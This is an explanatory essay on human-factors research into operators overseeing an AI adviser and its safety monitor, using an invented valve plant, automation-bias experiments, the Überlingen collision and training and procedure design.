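Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computerised monitoring aid with people who did the same task without one. They looked at omission and commission errors. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not signal it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or even when that information contradicts it.

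*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty students performed a simplified flying task for a little over an hour. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had the aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

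The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these as miss rates of 41 per cent and 3 per cent. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and the students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it.

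On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain these errors. Those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. People can apparently know that an aid is unreliable and still wait for its alerts before checking for themselves.

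The 41-to-3 contrast measures attention rather than correct action, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing one of the six critical events. The aid helped overall. Skitka reports an average of 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The claim in the 1999 paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true for the events the aid missed but not for the total score.

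Pilots, like students, make commission errors. Aviation Today describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had five other indicators for detecting a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Teaching people about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. It did not significantly reduce omission errors, and neither did adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The "Verify" reminder didn't help because when an aid misses an event, there is no instruction for the reminder to accompany.

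### How far the parallel holds

Few other experiments so closely resemble an operator working with a safety monitor. The aid monitored for problems and was usually right, and the person could have checked everything without it. Both groups faced the same six events, so the difference between them shows how having the aid affected their attention.

With an AI adviser and a monitor, one decision can involve both kinds of error. Suppose the AI recommends setting the valve to 40 per cent when it should be at 60, and the operator accepts this without looking at the plant because the monitor is silent. The operator has made a commission error with respect to the AI and an omission error with respect to the monitor. An operator who rejects sound advice because of a false alarm, without checking the displays, makes a commission error with respect to the monitor.

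The parallel with Skitka's experiment is imperfect because the comparison groups differ. Without the aid, Skitka's students watched the instruments themselves and noticed 97 per cent of the critical events. A valve operator without a monitor still has the AI, and already accepts 30 of its 100 unsafe recommendations. An operator who rejects only 70 per cent of unsafe recommendations has less vigilance to lose, so adding a monitor probably does less damage than adding Skitka's aid did.

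The operator's job also differs from that of Skitka's students, who could wait for the aid to prompt them, as it did for 94 events out of 100. The valve monitor gives no alert about 97 per cent of the time, but the operator must still decide whether to accept each recommendation. These decisions give the operator a regular occasion to look at the plant, unless accepting the advice has become automatic.

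Other differences make the laboratory results look optimistic. The students had perfectly accurate instruments and encountered an unannounced event about every 11 minutes, while the valve operator encounters a missed unsafe recommendation about every five weeks. An hour is also too short to show any complacency that develops over months.

### What silence leaves out

The discussion so far has assumed a monitor that catches 90 per cent of unsafe advice. When a monitor is much weaker, an alert or a silence can mean little. In the runway-detection test by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together caught 48 per cent of the model's errors and rejected about two in five of its correct outputs. They rejected 40.8 per cent of the images. The model was wrong on 24 per cent of the rejected images and 18 per cent of the accepted ones.

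Without any monitor, the model was wrong on 20 per cent of the images, so an operator would have learned little from either an alert or silence. An alert multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.2, compared with 45 for the invented valve monitor. If the valve monitor performed like the three runway monitors, it would raise about 3,900 alerts a year, or nearly 11 a day, and only 48 of the year's alerts would be genuine.

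The results for the separate monitors help explain this. The model was wrong on 22 per cent of the images that the approach-path monitor rejected and 21 per cent of those that the image-property monitor rejected. Both monitors did hardly better than rejecting images at random. For the health monitor, the figure was 38 per cent. Engineers may want the approach-path monitor to reject images from outside the permitted path even when the model gets them right, but such a rejection is still a false alarm to an operator who needs to know whether a particular output is wrong.

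The image-property monitor is a simple form of out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work by Joris Guérin and others for the view that such detection is "at best, a rough proxy" for the model's errors. A model can cope with unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Their tests with degraded images show both:

| Images | Model wrong | Rejected by the image-property monitor | Model wrong on accepted images |
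|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 23% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 41% |

Fog changed the properties that the monitor measured, so the monitor rejected nearly every image, although the model still handled about 70 per cent of them correctly. The blur nearly doubled the model's error rate but barely changed those properties, so the monitor rejected no more images than usual. An operator who knew only that the monitor was silent could not have known that two in five of the accepted outputs were now wrong.

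Something similar could happen in the valve plant. If a flow sensor becomes dirty and reads slightly high, every value may still lie within the range of the training data. The AI then recommends too small an opening, but the setting is still above the permitted minimum, so no check fails. Adding more checks for unusual river temperatures would not help, because the river temperature is normal.

A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence can also miss errors or raise false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) points out that changes in weather, lighting or sensor quality can make a model confident when it is wrong or unsure when it is right.

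Salvi and colleagues' monitor for a driving system uses records of when the model was right and wrong to find the conditions that go with errors, and expresses them as readable rules. A rule might, for example, combine clear weather, a city street, daytime and a certain image contrast. They report that on their driving data the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while keeping the system available.

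Readable rules might also help an operator judge what a silent monitor has checked. But the rules can include only the conditions that engineers chose to record. If nobody recorded whether the flow sensor was clean, no rule would cover it, and a dirty sensor would not trigger an alert.

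## New training and new procedures

If a dirty flow sensor gives the valve plant's AI a wrong reading and none of the monitor's checks covers dirt, only the operator can catch the error. To do that, operators need to know roughly where the valve should be, have some reason to suspect the sensor, and understand that a green light from the monitor doesn't mean the sensor is right. Training has to cover all of this. The plant also has to decide in advance what operators may do when the AI, the monitor and their own judgement disagree.

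There is little evidence on how to design the new training or procedures. Regulators and engineers have published lists of what operators should know, and human-factors researchers have drawn lessons from decades of experience with automation. These are expert judgements, not measurements of how well operators handle an AI adviser with a safety monitor after training.

### What the operator has to know

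Adelard lists six competences for people who use AI in nuclear operations:

- digital literacy, which includes noticing and solving problems with the technology
- computational literacy, meaning a grasp of algorithms, logic and how hardware and software interact
- AI and data literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the ability to judge the data behind an output
- linguistic literacy, for systems that communicate in ordinary language
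- ethical literacy, covering fairness, transparency and accountability
- knowledge of the plant and the application, good enough to do the AI's task by hand or with conventional tools.

In the valve plant the last of these matters most. An adviser that produces a number makes little demand on anyone's linguistic literacy, but an operator who can't set the valve unaided has nothing to compare the number with. Adelard collected the AI-related items from existing literature and calls for research to define the competences properly, so the list is provisional. It also leaves out the monitor. With a monitor in place, the operator should be able to answer questions on four subjects:

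| Subject | Example from the valve plant |
|---|---|
| The process | The river is at 8 °C and the plant is at half load. Roughly where should the valve be? |
| The AI | In which conditions has its advice been poor, and was it too high or too low? |
| The monitor | Which of the plant's sensors does the monitor check, and for what? |
| The AI and the monitor together | Which single fault could produce bad advice and a green light at the same time? |

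The hardest question is which faults affect both the AI and the monitor, because the answer depends on how both were built. One is the dirty flow sensor. Another is a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence, because a monitor that checks the model's confidence won't raise an alarm. Operators need a short list of these shared weaknesses, without the mathematics, and only engineers who know both designs can write it.

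*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, reaches similar conclusions. It summarises discussions with nuclear companies and other regulators about two uses of machine learning on images, and recommends that operators understand the AI's basic workings, intended scope, failure modes and limitations. The participants also agreed that safety cases will have to consider how greater reliance on AI affects skills, situation awareness and safety culture in both the near and long term. ONR regards this as particularly important when people keep responsibility for the final decision and when losing the AI would make human intervention necessary for safety, both of which are true of the valve plant.

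Operators can't learn an AI model the way they learn older equipment. *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024) points out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and readily see when it isn't working as expected. Nobody can memorise a neural network, so operators have to learn how it behaves from examples, and they can easily draw the wrong conclusions. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), a review of this problem, cites research in which people formed highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and then resisted correction. If that holds for plant operators, their first few weeks with the system matter a great deal, because a wrong idea formed then may persist through years of experience.

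### Why automation can increase the need for training

An operator with an AI adviser and a monitor may need more training, not less, than one who works alone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made a similar argument about automatic control in process plants in her paper *Ironies of Automation*.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, including any situation the automation can't handle. If the person has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work. Taking over therefore requires above-average skill and a below-average workload. But people build and keep such skill by controlling the process and seeing the results of their actions, and automation takes this experience away. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since people understand little of the theory unless they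 also use it.

Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who rely on skills that their successors will never have had the chance to learn. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

For example, suppose five operators share the work equally at the valve plant. With the original AI, each operator deals with about 18 genuine alerts a year. With an improved AI that gives unsafe advice only 10 times a year, each deals with about two. The plant is safer on most days, but the operators get almost no practice at handling genuine alerts, which is the job the plant keeps them for, so they have to practise in a simulator instead.

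Bainbridge's paper concerns automation that controls the process itself. When an AI only advises, the operator still makes the adjustments and so keeps some practice, at least if they work out their own setting before reading the AI's. Her argument also doesn't establish how fast skills fade, which has to be measured. Still, a follow-up, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies in much newer technology, including cloud computing. It relied on published or reported cases, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem is.

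Endsley argues that all of this applies to AI, and that AI makes some of it worse. Automation with fixed rules keeps behaving the same way, whereas an AI system may change without its users noticing. She therefore recommends training users both to do the task manually and to understand and work with the AI, with refresher courses as the AI's capabilities change. She has in mind systems that keep learning while in use. Adelard considers those infeasible to justify in most nuclear applications and mostly assumes models that stay fixed between updates. Fixed models make refresher courses easier to schedule, because plant management knows when operators' knowledge goes out of date.

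Operators can't be relied on to ask for a refresher when they need one. Endsley reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's situation awareness and their own estimates of it.

### A training programme for the valve plant

The programme below is an invented example, like the plant. A sensible starting point is to ask what the job already teaches. If the monitor is out of service for 2 per cent of recommendations and five operators share the work, an average year looks like this:

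| Event | Whole plant | Each operator |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 194 | about 39 |
| Genuine alert | 88 | about 18 |
| Unsafe advice while the monitor is silent | 10 | 2 |
| Advice given while the monitor is out of service | 200 | 40 |

In everyday work, operators get plenty of practice with false alarms and a fair amount with genuine alerts, but hardly any with unsafe advice that the monitor misses. An operator who accepts such advice may never find out that it was unsafe, and then learns nothing from it or learns that accepting advice is safe when the monitor shows a green light. Simulator time should go mainly to situations that operators don't learn to handle on the job.

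Initial training could have three stages. In the first, trainees run the simulated plant with the AI and the monitor switched off, until they can set the valve acceptably at different loads and river temperatures. In the second, the AI is on, and trainees write down their own setting before they see its recommendation because, as Endsley notes, people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it. Instructors would include real recommendations from the plant's records that turned out badly. The monitor is added in the third stage, so that trainees already know what the AI gets wrong and can see which of those errors the monitor lets through.

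The simulator then presents faults:

| Situation | What the operator sees | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| A dirty sensor overstates the flow | Green light, plausible advice that is too low | Notice the rising outlet temperature, compare a second instrument, open the valve further |
| The AI recommends less than the minimum flow | Alert, no recommendation | Set the valve by hand first and look for the cause afterwards |
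| The river is unusually cold, but the advice is sound | Alert beside the advice | Work out a setting independently, then compare |
| The river thermometer fails | The same alert | Find the disagreement with another thermometer |
| Technicians have switched off the monitor, and the advice is unsafe | Grey light, no alert | Check the advice in full |
| The AI fails during a change of load | Blank panel | Run the plant by hand, then take the AI back once conditions are steady |
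| Nothing is wrong | Green light, sound advice | Leave things alone |

The training includes an uneventful exercise because trainees who find a fault in every session will expect one, and will look harder in the simulator than they do at work. For the same reason, instructors shouldn't announce which situation comes next. The two cold-river exercises look identical at first, so operators learn that they can't tell from an alert which part of the system is at fault.

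No such list is complete. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and concluded that training should concentrate on general strategies instead of fixed responses. For the valve plant, such a strategy might be to stabilise the cooling, then find two independent instruments that agree, and only then work out what went wrong.

Refresher practice could consist of half a day in the simulator every three months and one hour a week of manual operation in the real plant. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with a simulator for plants where that is impractical. During the manual hour, held in steady conditions, the screen hides the AI's recommendation until the end, then shows it to give operators feedback on their own setting. If each quarterly session includes one unsafe recommendation under a green light, every operator sees four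 a year with feedback, in addition to the two real ones they may not notice. After each change to the AI or the monitor, operators would have a shorter session on what is different. Instructors would assess operators by what they do in the simulator, because self-ratings are unreliable.

### The Überlingen collision

Good training is not enough if the rules allow two trained people to do opposite things. This happened on 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A safety system had contradicted the main source of guidance, although the accident involved no AI.

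Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If a collision looks imminent, TCAS gives the crew an instruction to climb or descend. Two TCAS units coordinate, so that one crew receives a climb instruction and the other a descent. An air traffic controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and both were flying at 36,000 feet. The last minute went as follows, in coordinated universal time:

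- At 21:34:42, TCAS warned both crews of traffic nearby.
- At 21:34:49, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
- At 21:34:56, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing descended. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- At 21:35:03, the controller repeated the instruction to descend. He did not know what TCAS had told either crew.
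- At 21:35:24, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster.
- At 21:35:32, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, both descending.

The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Either source of guidance would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level, and the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below that level by the time of the collision.

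The BFU found that the controller in the Überlingen collision noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction, but it also criticised the regulations behind these errors. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found that the international rules on how pilots should respond to collision-avoidance systems were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently as a result. The Tupolev operator's manual described obeying the controller as a main defence against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, so a crew that read it could reasonably think the controller's instructions took priority over TCAS.

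A second safety layer was impaired that night. Maintenance work had put the Zurich radar system into a reduced mode that no longer displayed conflict warnings on the controller's screen, and he did not know this. He was working alone at two workstations, and the main telephone link to neighbouring control centres was down. His situation resembles that of a valve operator who reads a grey light as a green one, except that he had no indicator of the reduced mode to misread.

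According to FlightGlobal, the BFU's 21 recommendations included international rules requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions, and never manoeuvre against them, whatever the controller says. The BFU also wanted aircraft to send these instructions to the controller automatically, and it asked for back-up communications between control centres. The International Civil Aviation Organization's procedures now require pilots to follow TCAS even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also revised the TCAS software to make it better at reversing its instructions when two aircraft keep converging.

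### Who decides in the valve plant

Having the safety system always take precedence, the simplest lesson from Überlingen, suits TCAS but not the valve monitor. TCAS gives a specific manoeuvre and coordinates it with the other aircraft, and the crew has only seconds to act. The valve monitor only flags a setting, without offering an alternative, and about two in three of its alerts are wrong. Under the same rule, the operator would have to switch to manual control unnecessarily nearly 200 times a year, in addition to the times when it was necessary.

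The priority rule could instead depend on which check failed:

| Disagreement | What the operator does | Who may accept the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice breaks a fixed limit | Rejects it and sets the valve by hand | Nobody on shift |
| The inputs are outside the tested range | Works out a setting from the plant displays, then compares | The operator, if the two settings are close |
| The model is uncertain or unstable | Does the same, and checks the sensors | The operator and a colleague together |
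| The monitor is silent, but the operator disagrees with the AI | Uses their own setting | Nobody can impose it on the operator |

These priorities reflect how much each check can be trusted. The fixed minimum flow comes from the plant's hazard analysis, so an operator under pressure shouldn't dispute it. The AI's advice is often good even when its inputs are unusual, and the operator can check it by doing the calculation. The last row lets the operator disagree with the AI without permission, because requiring permission would make the AI closer to a controller than an adviser.

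A supervisor or an engineer on the telephone may give the operator instructions without seeing the alert, as the air traffic controller did at Überlingen. The plant should therefore show the alert to everyone who can influence the valve, and name one person whose decision counts until the disturbance is over. Adelard distinguishes between controlling an error, which means stopping it from causing more harm, and explaining or correcting it. In the valve plant, the operator would control the error and the engineers would explain and correct it. An operator who also has to explain the AI's fault during a disturbance will have less attention for the cooling water.

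*Override and bypass.* An operator overrides an alert by accepting one recommendation despite it, and bypasses a check by switching it off for a period. Operators need the power to override, within the limits in the table, and the system should record each override with a reason. A bypass is more dangerous because its effect lasts after the original reason has gone. During a week of unusually cold river water, for example, the monitor may raise many alerts, most of them false. Operators would then be most tempted to switch off the temperature check, even though the AI is outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. The operator receiving the alerts therefore shouldn't authorise a bypass alone. The shift supervisor and a safety engineer could approve it jointly, for one shift at most, and the status light should turn grey while the check is off.

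When the whole monitor is out of service, the plant can keep using the AI with full manual checking or switch the AI off as well. Over a year, the AI makes 200 recommendations in these periods, two of them unsafe. If operators still stop 70 per cent of unsafe recommendations, as they did before the plant had a monitor, they will carry out 0.6 unsafe ones a year. If their checking has slipped and they stop only 40 per cent, they will carry out 1.2. Switching the AI off avoids these errors, but operators must then choose 200 settings unaided. This is safer only if they make a dangerous mistake in fewer than 0.3 per cent of those settings (or 0.6 per cent if their checking has slipped), which the plant can test in the simulator.

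Another argument for switching the AI off is that making 200 settings a year manually gives operators good practice. A reasonable compromise would be to switch it off during planned maintenance in steady conditions, but keep it on, with full checks, if the monitor fails during a disturbance.

The alert threshold affects how operators should interpret both an alert and the absence of one, though they can easily regard it as a nuisance setting. If engineers change the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an alert becomes about twice as likely to be genuine, but unsafe advice also becomes about twice as common among the recommendations that raise no alert. An operator who noticed only that the monitor had become quieter would probably draw the wrong conclusion about what its silence means. The plant should therefore treat a threshold change as a change to the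 safety design. Engineers should propose it, someone independent should review the hazards, and every shift should be told what has changed before starting work under the new threshold.

The sources differ on how much to recheck after an AI update. Adelard warns that any change to what goes into training, even the order of the data, can significantly alter the resulting model, and expects that most such changes will require complete revalidation. ONR writes that not every change does, and wants a proportionate way of deciding what to repeat. The two disagree less than they seem to, because ONR is also considering changes such as planned maintenance, which may not alter the model. Adelard's rule seems right for a retrained model, which can fail on cases that the old one handled well, even if those cases have no visible connection to what the supplier meant to improve.

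The monitor needs rechecking too, even if it hasn't changed. Its coverage was measured on the old model's errors, and the new model will make different ones. An update can also change what a given confidence value means, which affects any health monitor that uses it. The operators' mental models also describe the old system. Endsley recommends testing each changed AI system with human users before deployment. In the valve plant, a few operators could go through the simulator exercises with the new version, and the old version should remain available in case the results are poor.

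The plant also needs a rule for when to return work to the AI after a failure, which the three nuclear regulators list among the issues to settle. The rule might require that the plant has been steady for half an hour, that the AI's recommendations again agree with the operator's settings, and that an engineer has either found the fault or ruled out the dangerous causes.

### Legal duties and regulators' expectations

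Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The supplier must make it possible for these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

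Article 26 places duties on the deployer, here the company running the plant. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the system works and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

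Neither set of duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

The Act may not cover the valve plant, because its list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not process plants in general. In a power station, a monitor that uses machine learning might qualify as a safety component more clearly than the adviser it monitors, since the Act defines such components partly by their safety function. Even where the duties do apply, the two articles require competence and training for oversight but do not specify how much of either, and they do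 not mention the ability to do the task without the AI.

Three nuclear regulators suggest that training programmes cover how to identify AI failures, how to take control from the AI or correct it, and how to restore it afterwards. They also raise the question of keeping a minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI supports. They state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. ONR's 2026 report is not a formal regulatory position either.

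In practice, existing nuclear rules cover much of what AI-specific standards do not. The three regulators discuss a company that wants an AI adviser in a reactor control room. No standard exists for that case, so they would expect the company to choose the most suitable standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify where they do not fit AI, and deal with the remaining risk. British law sets goals instead of prescribing methods. A company there has to show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and if its case depends on an operator taking over from the AI, it will need evidence that the operator can do so.

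### Can training make up for a task people do badly?

Some human-factors researchers doubt that more training and procedures are the answer. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem bigger, to the field's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. The valve plant can be seen as an example. The company bought a monitor because the AI was unreliable, then needed training because of the monitor, and then wrote procedures that operators have to learn and then recall during a disturbance.

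The objection is strongest when the task is watching a system that almost never goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Teaching them that attention matters doesn't change this. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, teaching students about omission and commission errors significantly reduced only their commission errors. Longer training with feedback might do better, but the result fits the idea that training helps people respond to something in front of them and does much less to make them look when nothing prompts them.

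Procedures have a similar limit because they cannot cover every situation. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions do not apply. The table of disagreements above covers four cases, but a real disturbance could combine three of them or fit none.

All of this applies less strongly to manual intervention. Setting a valve by hand, comparing two thermometers and bringing an overheating plant back under control are skills that people can learn by practising with quick feedback. Even a perfect alert is of little use to an operator without these skills, who will know that the advice is wrong but not what to do instead. The objection therefore seems right about vigilance but mostly wrong about taking over. It is a reason to change the parts of the operator's task that nobody could do well, and to spend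 the training time on the parts that people can learn.

It should also affect what a plant claims in its safety analysis. Before claiming that trained operators will stop 70 per cent of the unsafe advice its monitor misses, the valve plant has to measure the rate in simulator exercises that give no hint of a fault. If operators stop only half, five of the ten recommendations missed each year will reach the valves instead of three, and the analysis should use five.

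Adelard notes that companies may introduce AI partly to use less skilled, cheaper operators. A plant that saves money this way can't also rely on those operators to run the process by hand when the AI fails.

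## Why operators check less and practise less

Training can teach the valve plant's operators to run it by hand, but whether they keep that skill depends on how often they use it in their daily work. Suppose the monitor has been running for a year and its light is green when an operator accepts a setting of 40 per cent, although the plant needs 60. The operator may have looked less carefully because the monitor was checking too, grown used to a system that is nearly always right, or been too sleepy at the end of a quiet night to take in the outlet temperature. Or they may have read the temperature properly but no longer known that it was too high for a setting of 40 per cent.

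These effects have different causes and develop at different speeds, and a remedy for one may not help with another, though people often call them all complacency. The experiments on them were done in quality inspection, simulated flying and colonoscopy, not with monitored AI advisers, so applying their results to a safety monitor is an inference.

### Less effort because something else is checking

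Two checkers are most useful when neither affects the other. The valve operator used to stop 70 per cent of unsafe recommendations, and the monitor flags 90 per cent. If the operator checks as before and acts on every genuine alert, 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1) of unsafe recommendations get past both.

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this kind of calculation in a paper on guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding them could increase the risk they were there to reduce, and he described three ways this could happen:

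- A common-mode error is a single fault that disables everything. An extra aircraft engine makes it less likely that every engine stops, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. An extra guard might be working for the attackers.
- Shirking means that each person does less because others will do the job.
- Overcompensation means that people who feel safer take more risks. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a machine with a second limit detector, which makes people willing to run it past the first limit.

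All three could occur in the valve plant. A crash in the monitor's software might also blank the AI's panel. The operator might only glance at a recommendation they would once have worked through. Managers might run the plant closer to the minimum cooling flow because they expect the monitor to warn them if they go too far.

Sagan's argument establishes that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. To illustrate shirking, he assumed that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong the effect really was. He tried a milder assumption, in which each added guard leaves the others with 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness. If *n* guards work independently and each has effectiveness *e*, the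 force as a whole succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which gives:

| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A third guard slightly weakens the force under Sagan's assumption and strengthens it under Bunn's, but a second guard helps under both. Two guards would reach 94 per cent if neither shirked, so Sagan's assumption cancels about half of the second guard's benefit. The valve plant is adding a monitor as a second checker, and the monitor can't shirk. If the operator makes less effort, the monitor's benefit will therefore probably shrink but not reverse, unless something else goes wrong too.

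Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, came to a similar view by simulating a guard force that keeps growing while people feel insecure. In the simulation, security fell because of common-mode errors. Shirking wasted guards and made these errors more damaging, while overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more exposed to them.

### The circuit-board experiment

Sagan was writing about people who rely on other people. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people also put in less effort when their partner is a machine. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone.

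In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each image was blurry except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board the student examined and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The researchers told the rest that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and these students saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot moved as if inspecting the boards, but the researchers had chosen the marks beforehand.

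The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the images, but only 19 of the 24 in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects the robot left unmarked, missing about 15 per cent. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30, missing 34 per cent.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered or in how long they took. Both uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with a robot partner looked at the boards but took in less. They compare this with an earlier study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Nobody measured the students' mental effort, so lower effort is only a proposed explanation of the result.

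The result is also fairly weak statistically. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07 for the reported test statistic (*Z* = −1.83). If the effect is real, a plant can't detect it just by checking that operators still open the right displays, because they can open a display without reading it.

Seeing what another checker found may reduce people's effort more than just knowing that someone else is checking. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, either alone or as one of two people who took turns. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither searched less than people working alone. In another experiment, the second person saw marks supposedly made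 by a partner. The marks were always correct until they stopped in the last quarter of the images. These second searchers took 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second searchers was statistically significant.

Cymek also reviews earlier experiments with larger effects. In one, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks, and those who saw the ratings of a very reliable partner checked much less. In another, people reviewed a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable.

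An operator with a safety monitor is in much the same position as the people who slackened most. The operator has other work to do and sees the monitor's result before deciding, and a green light is nearly always right.

### Complacency and falling vigilance

The robot in the circuit-board experiment had been right 72 times in a row before it missed a defect, so the students may have been responding to its record rather than to having a partner. Cymek's later results support this explanation, because a partner whose work nobody could see made no difference. Apparent social loafing around a machine may therefore be largely complacency, which grows with experience of a reliable system.

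*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Participants in a simple flight simulator tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

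People whose automation performed at a constant level noticed about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation varied noticed about 82 per cent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. On average the automation missed about the same share in both cases, so people seem to have stopped looking because its performance was steady. When monitoring was the only task, however, people noticed most of the missed malfunctions whether or not the automation varied. People with other tasks were therefore able to check the automation but gave their attention to other things.

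The valve plant's monitor is like the constant automation because it catches about 90 per cent of unsafe advice every month and the operator has other duties. But the plant's failures are much rarer than those in the simulator, and 20 minutes in a laboratory can't show how operators' checking changes over a year.

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert over time, can decline even in someone who distrusts the machine. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked 16 people to supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose wrongly at 7 per cent of the obstacle clusters on one day and at 40 per cent on another. About every two minutes, participants reported on a second screen what they had just been thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up about 30 per cent of the answers in the first ten minutes and 47 per cent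 in the last ten. The error rate did not significantly affect how often people's minds wandered, although they trusted the worse autopilot less. Plant operators who were warned not to trust the monitor might therefore still find their minds wandering on a long shift.

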